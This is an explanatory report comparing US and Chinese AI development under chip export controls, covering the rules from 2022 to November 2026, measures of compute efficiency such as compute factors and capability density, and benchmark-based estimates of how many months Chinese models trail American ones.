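# Performance per unit of compute and absolute capability as measures of US and Chinese AI development under chip limits

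## AI chips, export controls and the two ways of comparing countries

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading AI models. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China, so Chinese developers have much less computing power than their American rivals. The countries can be compared on two measures, and a country can lead on one while trailing on the other. Absolute capability is how well a country's best model performs, regardless of the resources used to build it. Performance per compute is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing work.

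### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by adjusting these numbers repeatedly to improve its outputs. They then run it to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Training and inference consist mostly of multiplying and adding. An AI chip is a processor that does far more of these calculations in parallel than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer.

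A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The step that AI chips repeat most often is a multiplication followed by an addition, A × B + C. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, follows the industry's convention and counts that step as two operations. Chip makers state speed in FLOP per second, written FLOPS, which is often confused with FLOP, the amount of work. Ten thousand chips that each perform 300 trillion operations per second could do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A real training run gets well below that maximum, partly because the chips spend some of their time waiting for data.

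Because of that waiting, memory bandwidth (how much data a chip can move in and out of memory per second) matters as well as raw speed. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that training needs plenty of both, while for inference memory bandwidth often matters more. Training also spreads a single model across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so the links between chips matter too, and they turned out to be the weak point of the first US controls.

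"Compute" means the calculations that AI chips perform, or the chips themselves. Laboratories use it for experiments, including small models that test an idea, runs that fail and large models that are never released. They also use existing models to write synthetic data for training new ones. The final run then produces the model that the laboratory releases. Here, "training compute" means the compute for that final run alone, and "R&D compute" also includes everything that led up to it. A figure for a famous model's training compute can therefore leave out much of the compute behind it. After release, the model uses "inference compute" to answer each request, including requests from the laboratory's own staff.

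### The export controls, 2022 to 2026

BIS issued the first controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, on October 7, 2022. They covered both advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The chip controls effectively banned selling China anything as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and the equipment controls kept China from simply making its own replacements. McGuire argues that the equipment controls have held SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at the 7-nanometer generation of technology, which Nvidia last used for the A100. McGuire also estimates that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei's 2025 output was about 5 percent of Nvidia's in total computing power.

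The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculation and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the calculation speed but reduced the data exchange speed, and could legally sell the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, to China. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, BIS came to believe that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". On October 17, 2023, BIS announced that it was dropping the test of data exchange speed. Officials said the new criteria would cover both the A800 and the H800, Export Compliance Daily reported.

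Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Under the 2023 US export rule, a data center chip needs a license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's advanced logic circuits. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from getting the same total computing power from a larger number of smaller chips.

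The 2023 rule also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and extended the controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. CSET pointed out at the time that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips through cloud providers, including American ones.

Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, stayed under the new limits. It is a cut-down version of the H200, with less than a sixth of that chip's processing power, and for most of 2024 and 2025 it was the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too, which halted sales. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licenses. China then kept H20s out, which McGuire thinks was almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

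On December 8, 2025, President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 itself in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Among other things, the seller has to certify that its shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half its shipments to US customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export. The relaxation applies only to chips going to China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data center abroad still faces a presumption of denial.

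*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the US policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that analysts expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. Actual purchases also depended on Beijing, which by early 2026 was reportedly approving imports selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also bought a minimum quantity of Chinese chips.

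### The rule of November 2026

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could often rent chips that they could not buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Engineers in Beijing could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia without any controlled item entering China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has supplied such capacity to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating it for possible violations of the chip controls, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

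BIS filed a rule against this kind of renting on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. Its stated aim is to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). The rule covers both chips and rented capacity, but it restricts renting through controls on chip shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes how it works. A seller now needs a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, and to foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

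That threshold is quite small. About 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 would reach it, or somewhat more H200s. McGuire estimated that the largest data center operating in late 2025 had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. Anyone renting enough capacity in one place to train a leading model would far exceed the threshold.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries. Data centers already over the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

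It is hard to say this early how restrictive the rule will be. BIS can still approve a sale that requires a license. Tang and Tran warned in February, before the rule existed, that customers can get around any threshold of this type by spreading a job over many small rentals. The rule partly addresses this by adding together data centers that share workloads over a network. A single training run across several sites would probably count as sharing a workload, but separate experiments, or inference for separate groups of users, might not.

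Chinese models released up to the start of December 2026 come from the period when renting chips abroad was generally lawful, so counting only the chips inside China understates the compute that their developers could use.

### Two laboratories

Suppose laboratory A trains a model on 10,000 chips, and the model scores 80 on some test. Laboratory B trains for the same length of time on 1,000 chips of the same type, and its model scores 75. A has the better model, and B has come close with a tenth of the chips.

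A is ahead in absolute capability, and for many purposes that is the only comparison needed. A customer choosing a model cares about its score and price. A government worried about what a rival's model could do to its computer networks also cares about capability, since an attack does just as much damage if the model was expensive to train. Performance per unit of compute helps answer what B could do with A's chips, and how far B would fall back if it lost half of its own. Export controls raise these questions because they affect models only by limiting compute.

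Performance per compute is unrelated to the "performance density" of the export rules, though the two are easy to confuse. Performance density and TPP describe a chip's hardware, so they are the same whether the chip trains an excellent model, a poor one or none. They don't fully capture even the hardware's performance. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's H100, but according to McGuire, researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found that it performs only 60 percent as well. Neither number reflects the skill of the people who use the chip, which is a large part of what a comparison of A and B is meant to measure.

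B may be less than ten times as efficient as A, for two reasons. First, "a tenth of the chips" describes only the final run, and B may have used a lot of compute on experiments beforehand. Second, A has the higher score. Further improvements usually take more compute as models get better, so A may have used most of its chips on the last five points. If A could have reached 75 with 3,000 chips, B needed a third of the compute to reach the same score. If A could have reached 75 with 1,000 chips, B is no more efficient.

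## Why efficiency matters when chips are scarce, and how it is defined

How good a model a developer can train depends on how much compute it has and how well it uses that compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expresses this as a function, which in slightly simplified notation is p = f(C), where C is the training compute, p is the performance of the finished model and f stands for the developer's methods. Better methods change f, so the same C yields a better model. Export controls can limit C by blocking chip shipments to China, but they can't stop engineers there from finding better training methods.

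If controls hold a country's compute at a certain level, its developers can still make progress by using that compute more efficiently. Predicting their next models therefore requires knowing how much they get out of a given supply of chips, as does judging how much a million H200s would help them or how far losing rented capacity in Malaysia would set them back. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls laboratories in this position "compute-poor" and examines whether efficiency could let them compete with rivals that have ten times as much compute.

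The premise is a simplification, because Chinese companies have kept adding compute by using weaker chips, renting capacity abroad and using Huawei's chips. The argument still works if adding compute is merely slower or more expensive for them than for their American rivals, but it gets weaker as compute becomes easier for them to get.

A more basic objection is that a model's capability depends on effective compute, which is the product of efficiency and compute, and not on efficiency alone. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes better methods as shifting the curve of capability against compute to the left. Each level of capability then takes less compute by some factor, and multiplying the actual compute by that factor gives the effective compute. A laboratory that is three times as efficient as its rival but has a tenth of the compute has three tenths of the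 rival's effective compute, and will train the worse model. A ranking by efficiency alone could easily put a small university group at the top. Efficiency alone is therefore a poor basis for ranking countries, but it can be used with a count of compute to predict what a country's developers will build.

Efficiency gains also tend to spread. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for any given result, and everyone learns it. Smaller developers can now train models that only larger ones could train before, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But larger developers stay ahead because they can train better models with the compute they already have, which is the performance effect. Epoch AI points out that if both sides gain equally from a new method, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. When comparing countries, then, only the efficiency gains that one side has and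 the other lacks matter.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei uses efficiency to argue for tighter chip restrictions. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and wrote the essay in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model. He argues that when a method gets cheaper, developers spend the same money on a better model instead of buying fewer chips, because better models are worth so much to them. Arithmetic supports part of his case, since a developer that gets three times as much out of every chip also gains three times as much effective compute from each additional chip.

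### Why score per FLOP misleads

The obvious measure of efficiency is a model's score divided by the FLOP used to train it. This ratio is less useful than miles per gallon, because the last few points of a model's score may take most of the training compute, as with laboratories A and B. A car goes about as far on its tenth gallon as on its first.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how fast scores rise with training compute from a regression on 809 models. Their test was MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Without the adjustments for release date and developer, the relationship is

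log-odds of score = a + b × log₁₀(compute), with b = 0.79.

The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50 percent has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while a score of 80 percent has odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39. The constant a depends on the test and on the training methods of the time. The slope b means that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, however much compute the developer starts with. The gain in percentage points shrinks as scores approach 100 percent, so going from 50 to 60 percent takes about 3.3 times the compute, while going from 80 to 90 percent takes nearly 11 times.

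Now take two laboratories that are equally efficient, in the sense that both are exactly on this line. The first trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and scores 80 percent. The second has 10²⁵ FLOP, so its log-odds are 1.39 − 0.79 = 0.60, which is a score of about 64.5 percent. It gets four fifths of the score from a tenth of the compute, so score per FLOP makes it look eight times as efficient. Over a wider range the distortion is much larger:

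| Training compute (FLOP) | Score on the line | Percentage points per 10²⁴ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁷ | 89.8% | 0.09 |
| 10²⁶ | 80.0% | 0.80 |
| 10²⁵ | 64.5% | 6.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 45.2% | 45.2 |

All four rows describe the same methods, but the ratio in the last row is about 500 times the ratio in the first, so a country could raise its score per FLOP simply by losing chips. This bias is especially serious in a comparison of the United States and China, because export controls limit China's chip supply and so push it toward the last row.

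Guessing also distorts the ratio of score to compute. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten answer options, so a program that picks at random gets around 10 percent right with almost no compute, which makes its ratio extremely high. Mertens and colleagues correct the scores for guessing before they fit the line.

AIMultiple's *Intelligence density*, a comparison of 99 language models, uses the plain ratio, dividing capability scores by active parameters, training compute and price. Its index rises from 100 in 2023 to about 1,468 in 2026. Training methods improved a lot in those years, but this kind of index also rises whenever developers release smaller models.

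The top half of the fraction has a further problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning one on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. If that is right, there is no special reason to use percentage points as the unit. Squaring every score, for example, would keep the models in the same order but change every ratio of score to FLOP.

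### The compute factor

Fixing the score and comparing the compute works better. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a similar measure for the cost of running AI agents, defined as the smallest expenditure that reaches a target score. The equivalent for training is the compute that some reference developer would have needed to reach the same score. This requires only a judgment that two models are equally good, so Lewis's objection has much less force. The objection returns if nobody has observed the reference developer at that score and the analyst has to estimate the compute from a fitted curve. The reference developer must also be able to reach the score. METR's measure likewise has no finite value for a model that can't reach the target.

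The compute factor, M, is how many times more compute the reference developer would need. Suppose that a developer with compute C beats the score expected from its compute, and let d be the difference in log-odds:

log-odds of score = a + b × log₁₀(C) + d.

A reference developer on the line reaches the same log-odds with compute M × C:

log-odds of score = a + b × log₁₀(M × C) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + b × log₁₀(M).

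The two expressions are equal when d = b × log₁₀(M), which gives

M = 10^(d/b).

Mertens and colleagues convert their regression results into compute factors in this way. Amodei calls the same idea a "compute multiplier". In his example, a multiplier of 2 lets a developer get for $5 million a result that used to cost $10 million.

Suppose that the second laboratory had scored 72 percent with its 10²⁵ FLOP, rather than the 64.5 percent the line predicts. Its log-odds are then about 0.94, so d is about 0.35 and M is about 2.8. The first laboratory would need about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same score. Since the first laboratory has 10²⁶ FLOP, the second is still 3.6 times behind in effective compute. The second laboratory's efficiency advantage has gone from none to a factor of 2.8, but its advantage in score per FLOP has only gone from eightfold to ninefold.

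The factor also helps estimate how a change in the supply of compute would affect a laboratory's score. If the second laboratory got 10²⁶ FLOP and kept its factor of 2.8, it would score about 85 percent and overtake the first. Losing half of its compute would lower its score from 72 to about 67 percent.

These results are quite sensitive to the slope. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at major developers, they got a slope of 1.10 for the models with less compute and 0.47 for those with more. For the same two laboratories, with scores of 80 and 72 percent, a slope of 1.10 makes the second laboratory's factor about 4, and a slope of 0.47 makes it about 1.1. With the flatter slope, a tenfold shortage of compute lowers a score by only eight or nine points, so the eight-point gap implies almost no difference in efficiency. The flatter slope is probably more relevant to the US-China comparison,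 where models near the frontier matter most. The regression also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and it stops in March 2025. A slope of 0.79 is fine for showing how the method works, but it wouldn't be a safe basis for measuring the leading models of late 2026.

A single factor also assumes that an advantage is equally large at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Most of the smaller improvements they tested gave about the same factor at every scale, but the change from the older LSTM design for language models to the Transformer did not. They trained small versions of both designs and compared the compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder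 one. They therefore treat the factor as a function of compute, and a value measured at one scale may not hold at another. If the second laboratory's scores followed a flatter line than the first's, with a slope of 0.6, it would score about 82 percent instead of 85 with 10²⁶ FLOP, and its factor would have shrunk from 2.8 to about 1.6.

The choice of reference matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, a type of Transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. For the United States and China, the natural reference is a leading US developer at the same date. Using an older US model credits the Chinese developer with progress that everyone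 has made since. If methods improve fourfold a year, a Chinese model that matches a year-old US model with a quarter of the compute has an efficiency factor of 1 relative to a leading US developer at the same date. Amodei used this reasoning to argue that the low training cost of DeepSeek's V3 was in line with the general trend.

### From effective compute to months

Effective compute also gives an estimate of the capability lag. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, M the follower's compute factor with the leader as reference, and G the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. The follower then has M/R times the leader's effective compute. The leader itself had that amount at the moment, some years ago, since when it has grown by a factor of R/M. Growth at a rate of G takes

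lag in years = ln(R/M) / ln(G).

With R = 10, G = 10 and equal efficiency (M = 1), the lag is one year. With M = 3 it is about six months. If M equals R there is no lag, and if M is larger the follower is ahead. At this growth rate, doubling either the follower's efficiency or its compute relative to the leader's shortens the lag by 3.6 months.

G combines growth in compute with improvement in methods. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the training compute of frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four to six. The rate for methods is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, sets side by side three estimates that amount to gains of roughly three to four times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of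 six, with a range from 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model at 16 to 60 times. With a tenfold compute gap and compute growth of five times a year, the formula gives these lags:

| Yearly gain from methods | G | Lag with M = 1 | Lag with M = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 17 months | 9 months |
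| 2 times | 10 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 15 | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6 times | 30 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 16 times | 80 | 6 months | 3 months |

A G of 10 is on the low side of most estimates, so the one-year lag is somewhat long. But Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the progress researchers have credited to new methods came from using a few methods at larger scale. A developer with less compute doesn't get that part of the gain, so counting it in G makes the lag look too short.

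The formula's most important assumption is that both sides share general algorithmic progress. G includes the leader's yearly gains from better methods, and holding M constant means the follower makes the same gains at the same time. Suppose methods double in value each year, as in the second row, and the follower uses last year's. Its M is then one half, and its lag is nearly 16 months instead of 12. If it never got any new methods, the lag would grow by another 3.6 months every year. Sharing can also lengthen the follower's lag. If its M is 3 because of a technique it publishes, and the leader adopts that technique, M returns to 1 and the lag grows from six months to a year.

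It is uncertain how far the assumption holds. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI had published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4. They wrote that new methods from the leading laboratories were spreading mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and researchers changing employers. These routes all take time, so a follower's M would be below 1 unless the follower had advantages of its own.

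The compute ratio also has to stay constant. If R went from 10 to 20 while M stayed at 3, the lag would go from about six months to ten. R, M and G also have to refer to the same kind of compute, so we can learn little about a gap in R&D compute from a factor calculated from training compute. The formula describes when developers can train a model, but outsiders usually see only when they release it.

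### Capability per parameter and capability per watt

Two other measures of efficiency often come up in this debate, and neither has training compute in the denominator. The first comes from China. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, a paper from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, define capability density as

capability density = effective parameters / actual parameters.

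A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. To estimate it, Xiao and colleagues trained six small reference models, with between 5 million and about 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They fitted a curve for how the models' errors fall with more parameters and more text, and used larger models to relate errors to test scores. This let them work backward from a score to a parameter count. MiniCPM-3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, had a density of about 3, so it performs like a reference model with about 12 billion.

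Across 29 open-weight models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend the paper calls the Densing Law. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* updates the figure to 3.5 months, based on 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. The research team has an interest in the result because it develops the MiniCPM models.

Like the compute factor, density compares inputs at a fixed score, so it avoids the bias of the plain ratio. It fixes the reference model's training data at 1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but not the training data of the model being measured. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. If two models each have 8 billion parameters, but one is trained on 1.5 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion, the second takes ten times as much training compute. It will normally score higher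 and so have a higher density. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to more and better data, and point out that Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. A developer can therefore raise its density by using more training compute, which export controls make scarce. Density is more informative about running a model, because the compute for each token depends on how many parameters the model uses.

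Measured efficiency also depends on what the test covers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on obscure facts, on the theory that a model can learn to reason more compactly but needs room to store each fact. Across 100 open-weight models, scores for a given size rose by 0.0013 a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Densing Law would have implied a rise of 0.0129. The paper calls this a falsification of the law, which seems too strong, since Xiao and colleagues used tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding as well as knowledge. A fairer reading is that small models have caught up with older, larger ones in some skills but hardly at all in how many facts they know. A compute factor also varies with the test, so a developer can have a high one in mathematics and a low one in factual knowledge.

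*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measures the efficiency of running a model as its average accuracy divided by the average power the chip draws while the model answers. The study tests models small enough to run on a personal computer, giving each the same questions, one at a time. Between 2023 and 2025, intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold, with a 3.1-fold gain from better models and a 1.7-fold gain from better hardware. Intelligence per joule of energy rose 18-fold, because newer chips also finish each answer sooner.

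Intelligence per watt doesn't hold the score constant, so it has the same bias as score per FLOP. A model that is half as accurate and draws a quarter of the power gets twice the value. The factor of 3.1 for better models is the rise in the share of questions that the best small models could handle, from 23.2 to 71.3 percent. Even a perfect model could now add at most another factor of 1.4, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. The measure also leaves out training, and it combines the model with the chip, so the same Chinese model would get different values on Huawei and Nvidia chips.

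## How far apart the best models are

In 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. Published estimates vary because they use different tests, compare different models and count the months in different ways.

Most estimates of the gap start from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks for AI models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and found that every leading model since 2023 was American. Barry applied the same method to cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The US government's AI testing center, CAISI (2026), ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, gives the gap as a percentage.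 Its figures appear in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

| Source | Test | Chinese models | Date | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Best at each time | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
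| CAISI | 16 benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Barry | ECI for cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | Not stated | Leading models, including GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Not stated | Leading models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | About 3% |

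Three of these rows compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. If a Chinese company has a closed model that is better than any open-weight one, the gap between the countries is smaller than these rows show.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models released years apart are hard to compare because they rarely have scores on the same benchmarks. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once it gets too easy, and older models have no results on the newer ones. The ECI addresses this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. If one model has a score only on an easy benchmark and another only on a hard one, Epoch AI can still put them on one scale, provided enough other models have scores on both. Those models' results show how much harder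 the second benchmark is.

Ho and colleagues developed the approach. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on it. On WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, that takes about 35 points.

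Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the observed benchmark scores, which are the only inputs. This is useful for measuring efficiency, because a capability score that already took compute into account would partly assume the answer.

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the ECI scale, so the zero point is arbitrary and only differences between scores are meaningful. Dividing an ECI score by FLOP would therefore be even less meaningful than dividing a percentage score by FLOP.

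The seven-month estimate uses data up to December 2025, and top scores on the index have risen a lot since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI hasn't published a new average lag for China, but it lists scores up to early August 2026, which are enough to calculate one. Six models set new Chinese records between January and July. Each came 4.4 to 7.8 months after the first US model to score at least as high, and the average lag was about 5.4 months.

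This way of counting tends to give short lags, because the first US model to reach a score has usually overshot it. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, is an extreme case. Its ECI is between those of OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, and it came out 130 days after o1-mini but only 34 days after o1. Epoch AI's minimum of four months fits the longer count. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) recommends fitting a trend line to each country's best models and measuring the time between the lines. This avoids the bias toward short lags but is slow to register a real change in the trend.

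### Eight months and three months

CAISI uses a simpler version of the same statistical method, with one slope for all tasks. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged V4 to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

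On the ECI, V4's lag is almost the same. V4 scores 149.2, just below GPT-5, which puts it 8.5 months behind. But four days before V4, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.0 and was only five months behind. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that K2.6 was better, but it shows how much the lag can depend on which model an evaluator picks. CAISI described V4 as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, so a better one that it had not evaluated may have existed.

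Raschka's three-month figure depends heavily on the date when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its paid service 52 days later, on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and released the downloadable version on November 4, after 64 days. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. CAISI's eight-month figure is a lag at release, so 52 or 64 days is a fairer comparison than three months.

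### Percentage points and months

Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap between the best US and Chinese models fell from about 15 percent early in 2026 to 9 percent in May, 6 percent in June and about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. A gap in percentage points shrinks when both sides get close to a benchmark's maximum score, so the drop from 6 to 3 percent doesn't show that China closed half of the remaining distance over the summer.

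Epoch AI's formula shows how large this effect can be. In a hypothetical example using ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of 145.4, the best Chinese model always stays exactly 5 ECI points behind the best US one. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the Chinese model is always 4.3 months behind.

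| US model's ECI | Chinese model's ECI | US score | Chinese score | Gap in percentage points | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 135 | 24.3% | 10.1% | 14.2 | 4.3 months |
| 150 | 145 | 72.4% | 47.9% | 24.5 | 4.3 months |
| 160 | 155 | 95.5% | 88.2% | 7.3 | 4.3 months |
| 170 | 165 | 99.4% | 98.4% | 1.0 | 4.3 months |

The gap falls from 24.5 points to 1 even though Chinese developers don't catch up at all. Near the top of the scale, it halves with every 3.3 ECI points of progress, which takes a little under three months. On a test like this one, the gap could have fallen from 6 points to 3 between June and September even if Chinese developers had gained no ground. On a test with WeirdML's slope, progress alone would take more than seven months to halve the gap, so Chinese developers would have to have caught up somewhat. ChinaTechNews and China Daily don't say which test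 Bloomberg Intelligence used, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from catching up.

Percentages from different tests aren't comparable. China Daily cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the US lead at 2.7 percent in March, two months before Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent.

A lag in months has the same unit on every test, and it doesn't shrink near the ceiling as long as the test can still distinguish the models. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks distinguish models poorly when scores are close to 0 or 100 percent. A more serious problem is that the amount of progress in a month changes. The frontier advanced by 6 ECI points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for models with it. Between June and November 2026, the US record rose from 162.5 to 174, a rate of nearly 28 points a year. At that rate, a three-month lag is about 7 ECI points, twice as many as at 14 points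 a year, so the difference in capability could double while China's lag in months stayed the same.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and its standing against the best US models varied by measure. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three US models were less than two months old. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ranked K3 third, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from that index and 4.4 to 5.3 months from the ECI.

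The tests measure different skills. By scaling01's count, 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks covered vision or agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps with tools), none covered cybersecurity, and none was a serious test of mathematics. Agentic work and short coding problems also make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

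K3's ECI score is quite uncertain. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, and Epoch AI later estimated 157.3, with a 90 percent interval of 154.7 to 159.7. K3 would be 7.1 months behind the first US model to reach its score at the bottom of that interval, and 2.8 months behind at the top.

Someone choosing a model for coding could reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis ranking. The ECI is probably better for estimating efficiency, because more training compute tends to improve a model at most tasks, while a developer can raise a few skills with fairly little compute by concentrating on them.

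### Training aimed at benchmarks

Once a benchmark's questions are public, developers can train a model on similar ones, which raises its score more than its general ability. American developers do this too, so it distorts the comparison only if one country's developers do it more. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates the gap.

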